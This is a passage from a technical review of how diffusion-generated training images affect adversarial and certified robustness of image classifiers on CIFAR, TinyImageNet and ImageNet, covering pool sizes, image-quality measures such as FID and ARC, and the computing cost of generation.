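The largest pool of generated images for CIFAR-10 has a thousand images for every real one. The same ratio on ImageNet would require about 1.3 billion generated images. But when Wang and colleagues kept the amount of training on CIFAR-10 fixed, ten generated images per real image gave more than 80% of the gain from a thousand. Ten per real image on ImageNet would be about 13 million.

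Their smaller CIFAR-10 pools suggest what to expect from the pools that the ImageNet studies actually used:

| Generated CIFAR-10 images | Relative to the training set | Gain in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1 time | 1.3 points |
| 100,000 | 2 times | 4.5 points |
| 200,000 | 4 times | 5.5 points |
| 500,000 | 10 times | 8.4 points |
| 1 million | 20 times | 9.0 points |

CIFAR-10 classifiers gained about five points when the generated pool was three to four times the size of the training set. Huang and colleagues' ImageNet gains of 3.26 and 4.94 points are close to this. The match may be partly a coincidence, since they used pretrained networks and a different attack budget, but it suggests that a larger pool could raise those gains. Sehwag and colleagues' ImageNet gain of 0.3 points is also about what we would expect from the CIFAR-10 results, since they had only one generated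 image for every three real ones. Gowal and colleagues gained 0.86 points, well below the CIFAR-10 gain with a pool of similar relative size, so a shortage of images cannot be the main reason for their result.

The number of generated images per class does not predict the gain well. With 10,000 per class and the same network, CIFAR-10 gained 4.5 points and CIFAR-100 gained about seven. With 5,000 per class, CIFAR-10 gained 1.3 points, while TinyImageNet gained 9.74 with a generator trained on ImageNet. Splitting a pool of images over more classes does not seem to hurt much in itself, perhaps because images of one class also help the classifier recognise others. Much of what the classifier has to learn, such as ignoring faint changes in texture, applies to every class.

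### CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both have 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels, and researchers attack both at 8/255. The main difference is that CIFAR-100 divides its images into ten times as many classes. The table shows robust accuracy for WRN-70-16, the larger of the two usual networks, with the gain over training on real images alone in brackets:

| Generated images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
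|---|---|---|
| None | 57.14% | 30.03% |
| 1 million, DDPM | 63.58% (+6.44) | 33.49% (+3.46) |
| 1 million, EDM | 65.54% (+8.40) | 38.69% (+8.66) |
| 50 million, EDM | 70.69% (+13.55) | 42.67% (+12.64) |

The DDPM results are from Gowal and colleagues, and the EDM results are from Wang and colleagues. The results without generated images come from an earlier paper by Gowal and others, who trained for 200 epochs. The runs with 50 million images lasted 2,000 epochs, so some of their gain comes from longer training. Generated images make this longer training possible by preventing robust overfitting.

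In 2021, generated images improved robustness on CIFAR-100 only about half as much as on CIFAR-10, as we would expect if having many small classes were a serious obstacle. In 2023, a million generated images improved robustness slightly more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. The classes and real photographs had not changed, so the number of real images per class could not have set a fixed limit on the gain.

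The EDM images that Wang and colleagues used were much closer to the real ones than the images from Gowal and colleagues' DDPM, with an FID of 2.09 on CIFAR-100 compared with 5.58. The labels were probably better too, because Gowal and colleagues had relied on a labelling classifier that got about a fifth of CIFAR-100's test images wrong, and Wang and colleagues did not.

Sehwag and colleagues' results suggest that the generator mattered more than the labels. They also requested classes directly, but from an older diffusion model, and a million images raised WRN-34-10 from 27.8% to 31.2% on CIFAR-100. That 3.4-point gain is only slightly larger than Gowal and colleagues' 2.5 points with WRN-28-10, and about half of Wang and colleagues' gain with the same network. The comparison is rough because the three teams trained differently.

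Sehwag and colleagues' gain on CIFAR-100 is also close to their 3.2-point gain on CelebA, which has only four classes. CelebA has larger images and far more of them per class, but here too the number of classes does not predict the gain.

### CIFAR-100 against TinyImageNet

TinyImageNet has as many real images per class as CIFAR-100 but gained much less from a generator trained on its own images. Wang and colleagues used WRN-28-10 with a million EDM images in both cases:

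| | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 100 | 200 |
| Real images per class | 500 | 500 |
| Values per image | 3,072 | 12,288 |
| Generated images per class | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Selection of generated images | Best 20% by classifier score | None |
| Generator's FID | 2.09 | Not reported |
| Gain in robust accuracy | About 7 points | 1.84 points |

The run with the ImageNet generator gained 9.74 points using the same classifier and the same 200 classes, each with 500 real images and 5,000 generated ones, again without selection. The classifier therefore had enough capacity to benefit from good images, and none of the other shared conditions prevents a large gain. The most likely cause of the small gain is the generator trained on TinyImageNet, although the ImageNet generator's result may be inflated if its training data included the test images.

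Image size may be part of the problem. The TinyImageNet generator had to learn four times as many values per image as the CIFAR-100 generator, from only twice as many photographs. However, *Analyzing and Improving the Training Dynamics of Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that EDM reached an FID of 2.22 on ImageNet at the same resolution as TinyImageNet, 64 pixels. That model learned 1,000 classes, but from about 13 times as many photographs as TinyImageNet has. FIDs for different datasets are not strictly comparable, because each measures the distance to a different set of real images, but the result shows that a diffusion model can handle 64-pixel images and many classes if it has enough data.

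The TinyImageNet generator may also have been undertrained or too small. If its FID were close to 2, poor image quality would be an unlikely explanation, and a lack of new information in the images would be a more likely one. A generator can get a good FID by producing images close to its training photographs, but such images add little to a training set that already contains those photographs.

### Coverage and the size of the classifier

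Gowal and colleagues' theory includes a condition that they call sufficient coverage:

$$\hat{\mu}(W) > 0 \quad \text{for every open set } W \subseteq \mathcal{X}$$

$\mathcal{X}$ is the set of realistic images, $W$ is any region of it, however small, and $\hat{\mu}(W)$ is the probability that the generator produces an image in $W$. A generator that never produces goldfish from behind fails the condition, but producing them once in a billion images is enough, because the theory assumes a classifier with unlimited capacity and unlimited training. At that rate, a pool of 5,000 goldfish images would almost certainly contain no rear views, so a real experiment needs a much stronger condition.

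To estimate coverage on CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues took 10,000 images from each generator and found the test image most similar to each one. They then counted how many different test images came up:

| Source of 10,000 images | Share of test images matched |
|---|---|
| Real training set | 52.3% |
| DDPM | 49.1% |
| StyleGAN2 | 48.3% |
| BigGAN | 39.1% |
| Gaussian fitted to each class | 12.2% |

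DDPM covered the test set almost as well as real photographs did. Gowal and colleagues did not report coverage for TinyImageNet or ImageNet, where a generator is more likely to miss parts of a class.

They also tested the effect of adding BigGAN images to the training data for one more class at a time. BigGAN images served as the real data, and the test set was 10,000 BigGAN images that the classifier had not trained on. The training data was 99% blurry images from the Gaussian model and 1% BigGAN images, which covered from zero to all ten classes.

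Larger networks benefited more from the added classes. With all ten classes present, WRN-70-16 had a robust accuracy 17.37 points higher than ResNet-18 trained on the same mixture. In a related test, Gowal and colleagues raised the share of BigGAN images, and the difference between the networks shrank. They conclude that a large classifier can make up for a poor generator if the generated images cover every class, and that classifier size matters less when the images are good.

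This experiment is a limited guide to ImageNet because it had only ten classes and its generated images were far worse than a diffusion model's. A class-conditional generator also covers every class by design, so any gaps in coverage would be within classes, and the experiment did not test for those gaps.

Datasets with more classes may require a larger classifier to get the full benefit of generated images. On CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 gained about one point more than WRN-28-10 from DDPM images, and between one and two points more from a million EDM images. On CIFAR-10, the two networks gained about the same from DDPM images, and the smaller one gained slightly more from EDM images. These differences are small and mostly come from single runs. All the TinyImageNet runs used WRN-28-10, so a larger network might gain more there too.

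### When some classes have very few images

CIFAR-10-LT is a version of CIFAR-10 with a long-tailed distribution, in which some classes keep most of their images and others keep very few. Such distributions are common outside benchmarks.

A classifier trained on classes of unequal size tends to favour the large ones. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions*, Yue, Mou and colleagues (2024) corrected for class size in the loss without adding images, and ResNet-18's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10-LT rose from 26.75% to 29.48%.

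Yue and colleagues also found that mixup and several other kinds of data augmentation improved robust accuracy, although most single alterations, including rotation, did not. Earlier studies had found no improvement from augmentation alone on balanced CIFAR-10. Yue and colleagues attribute the improvement to greater variety, which is consistent with the idea that classifiers with less data benefit more from new images. Generated images might help for the same reason, if the generator learns enough about the small classes.

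*Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) found that small classes in a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100 remain a weak point even for methods designed to help them. *Taming the Long Tail* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) improved both robustness and the balance between classes by adjusting the perturbations during training. These findings apply only partly to TinyImageNet, where all classes are the same size, and to ImageNet, where most are.

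Gowal et al., Sehwag et al. and Wang et al. all report the gain from generated images as an average over classes, so we don't know whether the images help most in classes that the generator reproduces well or in classes that are easily confused with others. To test the effect of the number of classes directly, one could train a new generator and classifier on each of three subsets of ImageNet, with 10, 100 and 1,000 classes, keeping the number of photographs per class and the ratio of generated to real images fixed. This would show whether the gain falls as classes are added.

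## How generated ImageNet images differ from real ones as training data

The number of classes alone does not explain the small ImageNet gains of 2021, so the generated images may be part of the reason. A generated image of a goldfish can look right to a person but still be a poor training example, because its fine texture is wrong or it resembles all the other generated goldfish. It may also be easier to classify than a photograph, which some researchers think helps robust training.

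### How much robustness can be lost between generated and real images

Suppose that a classifier trains only on generated images and becomes robust on them. Sehwag and colleagues prove a limit on how much of this robustness it can lose on real images. They measure robustness as an average distance instead of an accuracy:

$$\mathrm{Rob}(h,D) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{h(x')\neq y} d(x,x')\Big]$$

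Here $h$ is the classifier, $D$ is a distribution of labelled images, and $d$ is a distance between images, such as the largest difference in any pixel value. The term in brackets is the distance from image $x$ to the nearest image that $h$ does not assign to the correct class $y$. It is zero if $h$ misclassifies $x$.

The limit is the conditional Wasserstein distance between the real distribution $D$ and the generated distribution $\tilde{D}$:

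$$\mathrm{cwd}(D,\tilde{D}) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\inf_{J}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,\tilde{x})\sim J}\,d(x,\tilde{x})\Big]$$

For each class, $J$ pairs the real images with generated images of the same class, and the infimum gives the smallest average distance over all such pairings. The outer average is over the classes. Because images are paired only within a class, an image of a jellyfish labeled "goldfish" increases the distance.

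If the two distributions have the same class proportions, then for every classifier:

$$\big|\mathrm{Rob}(h,\tilde{D}) - \mathrm{Rob}(h,D)\big| \le \mathrm{cwd}(D,\tilde{D})$$

The proof rests on the triangle inequality:

1. Take a generated goldfish $\tilde{x}$ and its real partner $x$ in the best pairing.
2. Let $x'$ be the nearest image to $x$ that the classifier does not call a goldfish.
3. Since $\tilde{x}$ has the same label, $x'$ is an adversarial example for it too, at a distance of at most $d(\tilde{x},x) + d(x,x')$.
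4. Averaging over all pairs gives $\mathrm{Rob}(h,\tilde{D}) \le \mathrm{Rob}(h,D) + \mathrm{cwd}(D,\tilde{D})$. Swapping the roles of real and generated images gives the other half.

Sehwag and colleagues show that no smaller bound holds for every classifier and every pair of distributions. They move each real image part of the way toward its nearest adversarial example, which produces a distribution that reaches the bound. They also prove that if a fraction $p$ of the training distribution is real, the bound falls to $(1-p)$ times the distance.

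By that result, a real share of 0.8, as in Gowal and colleagues' ImageNet runs, cuts the possible loss by four fifths, while a share of 0.2 cuts it by only one fifth. Yet the best TinyImageNet run used 0.2. The theorem covers only the loss from training on the wrong distribution, not the benefit of a larger training set, which narrows the gap between robustness on the training images and robustness on new images from the same distribution.

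Robust accuracy can also be low even when the average distance to the nearest adversarial example is large. If every image is 5/255 from its nearest adversarial example, robust accuracy at 4/255 is 100%. If half the images are at 10/255 and the classifier gets the other half wrong (a distance of 0), the average is still 5/255, but robust accuracy is 50%.

The distance is also hard to estimate from samples of photographs. Sehwag and colleagues instead checked the bound on artificial data, drawing ten classes from 128-dimensional Gaussian distributions, for which a slightly looser version of the bound has an exact formula. The theorem gives a reason to want generated images close to real ones, but it does not predict how many points a given generator will add.

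### FID and a discriminator under attack

FID is the usual substitute for such a distance. It compares the features that Inception-V3, an ordinary classifier trained on ImageNet, computes for real and generated images:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

FID compares only the mean μ and covariance Σ of each set's Inception-V3 features. Two sets of images can match on both and still differ, including in fine patterns that these features don't capture but that affect adversarial training.

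Sehwag and colleagues tested FID on CIFAR-10 by training ResNet-18 adversarially on a million images from one generator at a time, with no real images. StyleGAN had a better FID than DDPM, 2.92 against 3.17, but training on its images gave a robust accuracy of 45.0% on real test images, compared with 53.1% for DDPM. StyleGAN still had the better FID when they recomputed it with features from a CIFAR-10 classifier.

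They propose a different measure, based on a discriminator, a network that tries to tell real images from generated ones. An ordinary discriminator is too good to be useful. Even with only four layers, it recognised 97.0% of images correctly for DDPM and 99.1% for StyleGAN. Sehwag and colleagues therefore let an attacker perturb both kinds of image and train the discriminator to resist. As the budget ε grows, the discriminator's accuracy falls toward 50%, which is chance, and it falls sooner when the generated images are close to the real ones. Their measure, ARC, is the area between this curve and chance:

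$$\mathrm{ARC}(D,\tilde{D}) = \int_0^\infty \Big(\mathrm{Racc}^*_\epsilon(D,\tilde{D}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big)\,d\epsilon$$

$\mathrm{Racc}^*_\epsilon$ is the robust accuracy of the best possible discriminator at budget ε. It was estimated by training a ResNet-18 discriminator at each of several budgets and averaging three runs.

| Generator | Source of labels | FID | ARC | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy after ordinary training |
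|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | Separate classifier | 3.17 | 0.06 | 53.1% | 94.8% |
| StyleGAN | Requested class | 2.92 | 0.32 | 45.0% | 91.2% |
| WGAN-ALP | Separate classifier | 12.96 | 1.09 | 43.5% | 92.3% |
| E2GAN | Separate classifier | 11.26 | 1.19 | 39.6% | 92.7% |
| DiffCrBigGAN | Requested class | 4.30 | 1.30 | 33.7% | 87.4% |
| NDA | Requested class | 12.61 | 1.43 | 33.4% | 84.9% |
| DiffBigGAN | Requested class | 4.61 | 1.55 | 32.4% | 86.7% |

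All the generators except DDPM are generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of generator. Ranking the seven by ARC gives exactly the order of their robust accuracies, while ranking them by FID is off by an average of 1.7 places per generator. Images from WGAN-ALP, which has the worst FID, gave a robust accuracy 11 points higher than images from DiffBigGAN. Across the generators, robust accuracy varied by 21 points and clean accuracy by 10.

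Labels may explain part of the pattern. A separate classifier with 99.0% test accuracy labelled the images for three of the four best generators, whereas the three worst used the requested class as the label. But the discriminator does not use labels, so the images themselves probably matter too.

Sehwag and colleagues prove that the Wasserstein distance between two distributions is at least four times their ARC. The proof uses the fact that if two paired images are within 2ε of each other, an attacker can move both to the midpoint, where no discriminator can tell them apart. The result is only a lower bound, so a low ARC does not prove that the distributions are close. The support for ARC as a predictor comes from these seven generators on one small dataset.

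The discriminator can also score individual images. Sehwag and colleagues sorted six million DDPM images into ten groups by this score and trained on each group together with the real images. Robust accuracy differed by up to four points between groups, so images from a single generator can vary considerably in how useful they are.

### The classification accuracy score on ImageNet

A more direct test of a generator is to train an ordinary classifier only on generated images and measure its accuracy on real ones. On ImageNet, researchers call this accuracy the classification accuracy score. By convention, they train a ResNet-50 and test it on ImageNet's validation set.

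Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification*, applied this test to Imagen, Google's text-to-image diffusion model, after further training on ImageNet. Their results are now three years old and involve no adversarial attacks, but they show in unusual detail what happens at different resolutions and pool sizes. The table also includes earlier generators, with scores from other papers:

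| Training images | FID at 256 pixels | Accuracy on real images |
|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep, a GAN | 6.9 | 42.65% |
| VQ-VAE-2, which generates compressed codes | 31.11 | 54.83% |
| CDM, a series of diffusion models | 4.88 | 63.02% |
| Imagen, 256 pixels | 1.76 | 64.96% |
| Imagen, 1,024 pixels | – | 69.24% |
| Real photographs | – | 73.09% |

FID also fails to predict classifier accuracy here. VQ-VAE-2's FID is more than four times as high (worse) as BigGAN-deep's, but training on VQ-VAE-2's images gave an accuracy 12 points higher. Azizi and colleagues attribute the weak results from GANs to poor image quality, too little variety, or both.

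The 1,024-pixel images gave 4.28 points more than the 256-pixel ones, even though Azizi et al. shrank them to 256 pixels before training. They do not know why, but suggest that the larger images capture more useful structure. Gowal et al. and Huang et al. both used 256-pixel generators for their robust ImageNet classifiers, so a higher resolution might have given them better training data.

Imagen was first trained on a large set of captioned images from outside ImageNet, so these results depend on external data. That data was not enough without further training on ImageNet. Azizi and colleagues cite two earlier studies that used Stable Diffusion without adapting it to ImageNet and found no improvement in accuracy on the standard validation images. A class name can have several meanings, and the images a text-to-image model usually generates for a class may differ systematically from ImageNet's.

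### Adding generated images to the real ones

Azizi and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 on all 1.2 million real images plus a growing number of generated ones. This table shows ordinary accuracy at the two higher resolutions:

| Generated images per real image | Real share of the training set | 256 pixels | 1,024 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 76.39% | 76.39% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 77.61% | 78.12% |
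| 2 | 0.33 | 77.16% | 77.48% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 76.52% | 76.75% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 76.09% | 76.34% |
| 7 | 0.12 | 75.28% | 74.72% |
| 9 | 0.1 | 75.04% | 73.70% |

At higher resolutions, one generated image per real image gave the best result. With four, the gain disappeared, and with nine, the 1,024-pixel images lowered accuracy by 2.69 points. At 64 pixels, accuracy kept rising up to nine generated images per real one. Azizi and colleagues suggest that small images contain less information for training, which leaves more room for generated images to help. They think the decline at higher resolutions may come from a bias in the generator.

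In this experiment, adding generated images also lowered the share of real ones, whereas adversarial training usually sets the size of the generated pool and the share of real images separately. The decline is therefore a reason for caution about training mostly on generated images, but it does not show that a large pool is harmful in itself.

Robust training also seems to work with a higher proportion of generated images than standard training does. Huang and colleagues used about three generated images per real image and improved both clean and robust accuracy, whereas Azizi and colleagues' gain had almost disappeared at that ratio.

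In ordinary training, larger or better-trained classifiers gained less from generated images. With one generated image per real one, accuracy rose by 1.78 points for ResNet-50, 1.56 for ResNet-152 and only 0.29 for ResNet-RS-152, a version with a stronger training recipe. Gowal and colleagues expected the opposite for robust classifiers. ResNet-RS-152 may have had less to learn from the generated images because its accuracy was already 82.81%.

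### Guidance and variety

Azizi and colleagues searched for the best guidance weight by generating 1.2 million 64-pixel images at each of several weights and training a classifier on each set. Both FID and the classification accuracy score were best at a weight of 1.25, where 1 means no guidance. They chose no guidance for the networks that enlarge the images.

Imagen's usual weights are far higher, at 10 for the first network and 20 and 8 for the next two. They produce more realistic pictures, but pictures of the same class look more alike. Higher weights also improved the Inception Score, which is higher when a classifier can recognise the images with confidence, but they made the images worse for training ordinary classifiers.

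In these sweeps over a single generator's settings, FID and the classification accuracy score were closely related. FID therefore seems useful for tuning one generator but unreliable for choosing between different kinds of generators.

### Whether generated images are easier to classify

The idea that easy images help comes from research on certified robustness, which proves mathematically that a prediction is robust instead of testing it with attacks. One method limits the network's Lipschitz constant $K$, the most its output can change per unit of change in the image. If the score for the predicted class exceeds every other score by more than $\sqrt{2}K\epsilon$, no perturbation of ℓ2 length ε or less can change the prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with this guarantee.

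Keeping $K$ small makes a network less flexible, and such networks often fail to fit even their training images. Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, trained them with different shares of real and EDM-generated images. These are certified accuracies at ε = 36/255:

| Real share | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.2% | 39.0% |
| 0.5 | 76.5% | 48.5% |
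| 0.33 | 77.1% | 49.2% |
| 0.25 | 78.1% | 50.1% |
| 0 | 75.4% | 47.6% |

Training on generated images alone beat training on real images alone by more than six points on CIFAR-10 and more than eight on CIFAR-100. Hu and colleagues argue that this is because generated images are easier to classify on average, not because they are of better quality. Their evidence is that accuracy on the training images rose faster with generated images. In their account, an inflexible network wastes capacity on memorising outliers and images near the class boundary. With generated images, these hard cases make up a smaller part of the training set, so the network can learn a more robust boundary elsewhere.

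The same idea could explain Azizi and colleagues' results. An ordinary network has enough capacity to learn something useful from hard images, so its accuracy falls when easy generated images reduce their share of the training data. The idea does not explain why accuracy kept rising at 64 pixels.

Hu and colleagues' evidence is indirect. Training accuracy can also rise quickly because the images are too alike, and their filter makes the pool easier. It removes the 20% of images for which a strong classifier gives the requested class the lowest probability, which discards difficult images along with mislabeled ones. They did not test whether removing the hardest real photographs would also help.

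Wang and colleagues conclude the opposite, that the generated images include some that are hard to classify robustly, and that these help. In their adversarial training on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the training images fell as they added EDM images, while accuracy on the test images rose. But they kept the amount of training fixed, so with a larger pool the network trained on each image fewer times and had less chance to memorise it. Training accuracy could have fallen for that reason even if the generated images were easier than the real ones.

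A better test would compare a robust classifier's accuracy on real and generated images that it was not trained on. Neither team reports such a test.

### Certified results on TinyImageNet and ImageNet

Hu and colleagues also trained their best network on TinyImageNet and ImageNet. On TinyImageNet, it reached 37.0% certified accuracy with images from an EDM generator trained only on TinyImageNet. On ImageNet, it reached 38.3% with two million images from a guided diffusion model, 3.3 points above the previous best. The earlier network had a different design and used no generated images, so this comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

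Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, list results for networks trained without generated images, which allow closer comparisons. BRONet is a certified network from 2025, and CHORD LiResNet is Hu and colleagues' network:

| Dataset | Network | Certified accuracy, without → with generated images | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 70.6% → 78.3% | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 40.2% → 49.1% | 8.9 |
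| TinyImageNet | CHORD LiResNet | 26.2% → 37.0% | 10.8 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 37.6% → 40.7% | 3.1 |

The gain of 10.8 points on TinyImageNet is surprising, because Wang and colleagues gained only 1.84 points in adversarial training with the same kind of generator and no photographs from outside TinyImageNet. Different teams produced the two results being compared, so part of the 10.8 points may come from other differences in training. But on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the two teams' results for this network without generated images differ by at most 1.2 points.

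If most of the gain is real, a generator trained on TinyImageNet can produce useful images. Wang and colleagues may have used a worse generator, or their unfiltered pool may have contained too many mislabeled images. Filtering added about 0.4 points to certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and more than one point on CIFAR-100, where Hu and colleagues say a larger proportion of the images were mislabeled. TinyImageNet has twice as many classes as CIFAR-100, so filtering might help even more there. But Hu and colleagues filtered with a classifier trained on 940 million outside images, so their TinyImageNet result also depends on external data.

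BRONet gained less than half as much from generated images on ImageNet as on the CIFAR datasets, and adversarial training shows a similar pattern. The small number of generated images may be one reason. Hu and colleagues used two million, fewer than two for each real ImageNet photograph. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of certified networks, cites a finding that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy.

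A much larger network can also reach similar accuracy without generated images. LipNeXt, trained without them, reached 40.3% on ImageNet with one billion weights and 41.2% with two billion, while BRONet reached 40.7% with 86 million weights and generated images. These percentages are for ℓ2 perturbations of 36/255, so they are not comparable with the robust accuracies at 4/255 under the ℓ∞ norm. Spread evenly over a 224×224 image, an ℓ2 perturbation of that size changes each colour value by less than a tenth of one level.

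LipNeXt's results also weaken the argument that generated images help because certified networks are inflexible. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, enlarging LipNeXt beyond a certain size raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy, which Hu, Hu and Fredrikson attribute to robust overfitting. Adding generated images solved the problem. Generated images therefore help networks that overfit as well as networks that underfit, and easy images are an obvious remedy only for underfitting.

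### The dispute over image quality

Huang and colleagues suggest that image quality "might not be the most essential factor" behind the benefit of generated data, and they cite the finding about easy images. Their own evidence is that a classifier trained with generated images needs fewer directions of variation in its features to keep its clean accuracy. They offer the suggestion about quality as an idea for future work and did not train classifiers on images of different quality.

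Wang and colleagues varied the quality of generated CIFAR-10 images by changing the number of sampling steps. The best images, made with 20 steps, raised robust accuracy by nine points. Ten-step images raised it by 8.4 points, and even five-step images, which had by far the worst FID, raised it by 3.4. Beyond 20 steps, FID and robust accuracy both got slightly worse. At 40 steps, FID was 1.88, compared with 1.82 at 20 steps, and robust accuracy was 0.32 points lower.

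On CIFAR-10, poor images therefore provide more than a third of the benefit, fairly good ones provide most of the rest, and further improvement adds little. Hu and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Adding images from an older diffusion model (FID 3.27) raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 6.4 points, and replacing them with EDM images (FID 1.79) added only another 0.5 points.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of generated images grew as generators improved. This also counts against easiness as the main explanation, because a perfect generator would produce images exactly as difficult as real ones, so better generators should help less. Easy images may still explain why poor generators help at all, and why certified networks do better when trained on generated images alone than on real ones alone.

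Varying the guidance weight could test this, because a higher weight makes images easier to recognise without changing the generator. If robust training needs easy images, robust accuracy should peak at a higher weight than the 1.25 that was best for ordinary training. If closeness to the real distribution matters more, the best weight should be about the same.

Image quality also seems to matter more on harder datasets. Replacing DDPM images with EDM images raised robust accuracy more on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet than on CIFAR-10, although other differences between the runs may account for some of this. ImageNet has more classes and larger images than any of these datasets, so Huang and colleagues' suggestion is least likely to hold there. The early gains were also smallest on ImageNet.

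## The computing cost of generation at higher resolution, and ways to reduce it

Generating better images, or more of them, takes more computing, and the computing needed per image rises steeply with resolution. On CIFAR-10, generating the images takes less computing than training a robust classifier on them. On ImageNet, generation can take several times as much computing as training, depending mainly on how many times the generator runs its network for each image.

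### A formula for the cost

The GPU time $T$ and the disk space $S$ for a pool of generated images are roughly:

$$T = N\,(K\,c + d), \qquad S = N\,b$$

- $N$ is the number of images generated. For $T$, it includes any that researchers later discard.
- $K$ is the number of network evaluations per image.
- $c$ is the GPU time for one evaluation.
- $d$ is the GPU time for decoding one image, which is zero for a generator that works directly on pixels.
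- $b$ is the number of bytes per stored image.

Wang and colleagues timed EDM on CIFAR-10, generating five million images on four A100 GPUs with different numbers of sampling steps. EDM's sampler evaluates the network twice in every step except the last, so 20 steps take 39 evaluations. The table converts their times to GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour) per million images:

| Sampling steps | Evaluations per image | GPU-hours per million images | Robust accuracy |
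|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 2.1 | 57.78% |
| 10 | 19 | 4.3 | 62.81% |
| 20 | 39 | 8.7 | 63.35% |
| 40 | 79 | 17.6 | 63.03% |

Each evaluation takes 0.22 to 0.23 GPU-hours per million images in every row, so the formula fits well. Cutting the steps from 20 to 10 halves the GPU-hours and lowers robust accuracy by about half a point. Filtering increased the GPU-hours for Wang and colleagues' pool from 9 to 44, because they generated five million images to keep one million.

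Other published speeds for 32-pixel images vary considerably. In *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*, Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025) generated 71 images per second on one A100, or a million in 3.9 hours. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process*, Ouyang, Xie and Cheng (2023) put the time to generate Gowal and colleagues' 100 million images at more than 99 GPU-days on older RTX 2080 Ti cards, or about 24 GPU-hours per million.

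### How each factor grows with resolution

A 64×64 image has four times as many pixels as a 32×32 CIFAR image, and a 256×256 image has 64 times as many. The computation in a convolutional layer grows in proportion to the number of pixels, and in an attention layer it grows faster. Larger images also tend to need larger networks, so $c$ usually grows at least as fast as the pixel count.

The number of evaluations can also grow with resolution. Wang and colleagues used 40 steps for TinyImageNet, twice as many as for CIFAR-10. If each evaluation takes four times as much compute, a million TinyImageNet images would take about 71 A100-hours, eight times the CIFAR-10 figure. This estimate is probably low, because EDM's ImageNet network has several times as many weights as its CIFAR-10 network.

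Multiplying the 20-step CIFAR-10 GPU time by 64 gives about 560 A100-hours per million images at 256 pixels, or 2,240 for four million. Latent diffusion avoids much of this computation by running the network on a compressed grid. William Peebles and Saining Xie, who introduced the diffusion transformer in 2023, report 119 billion operations per evaluation for their largest model at 256 pixels, counting each multiply-add as one operation, compared with 1,120 billion for Dhariwal and Nichol's pixel-based model.

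Classifier-free guidance can double $K$, because it needs two predictions instead of one. Supplying a label without guidance adds almost no computing time. In Wang and colleagues' timings, class-conditional generation at 20 steps took 1% longer than unconditional generation.

Decoding adds little computation to a long sampling run but can account for a large part of the total when the generator needs only one or two evaluations.

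### The cost of adversarial training

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, counted the operations in adversarial training with TRADES, using one forward pass through the classifier as the unit. With $k$ attack steps, their count for each training image comes to:

- $2k$ for the attack. The backward pass in each step costs only about one unit, because it computes gradients for the image and not for the weights.
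- 1 for the prediction on the unmodified image, which the attack tries to move away from.
- 2 for the predictions in the TRADES loss, on the unmodified and the attacked image.
- 4 for the final backward pass, which covers both images and computes gradients for the weights.

The total is $2k + 7$ for $k$ attack steps, compared with about 3 for ordinary training. This gives 27 for the ten steps usually used on CIFAR-10 and 13 for the three steps common in ImageNet studies.

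Wang and colleagues' timings allow a comparison of generation and training on CIFAR-10. They report 3.45 minutes per epoch for WRN-28-10 on four A100s and 9.93 minutes for WRN-70-16 on eight. These are estimates, because they assume that generation time grows in proportion to the pool and that batch size does not change the time per epoch:

| Classifier | Pool | Epochs | GPU-hours to generate | GPU-hours to train |
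|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million, filtered from 5 million | 400 | 44 | 92 |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 2,400 | 175 | 552 |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 2,000 | 437 | 2,648 |

Training costs more in every row.

### An estimate for ImageNet

Huang and colleagues do not report how long their four million 256-pixel images took to generate or how many sampling steps they used. But their training time gives a rough idea of how fast their GPUs ran, and from that we can estimate the generation time:

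1. An epoch took about 20 minutes on four H100 GPUs, or 1.33 GPU-hours. A 100-epoch run therefore took 133 GPU-hours.
2. With three attack steps, each training image takes 13 forward passes by Bartoldson and colleagues' count. PyTorch's torchvision library lists 17.6 billion operations for one forward pass of ViT-B/16.
3. If an epoch contains 1.28 million images, each GPU performed about 61 trillion operations per second.
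4. LightningDiT is about the same size as Peebles and Xie's largest model and processes the same number of grid positions, so one evaluation should also take about 119 billion operations. At the speed from step 3, that is 1.9 milliseconds.

The table applies this to two sampling settings. The cheaper one has 50 evaluations without guidance. The more expensive one has 500, which corresponds to the 250 steps that Peebles and Xie used, with guidance at every step. Disk space is for uncompressed images, at one byte per colour value:

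| Pool | Evaluations per image | Estimated GPU-hours | Disk space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million, 32 pixels | 39 | 9 (A100, from Wang and colleagues) | 3 GB |
| 4 million, 256 pixels | 50 | 110 (H100) | 790 GB |
| 4 million, 256 pixels | 500 | 1,100 (H100) | 790 GB |
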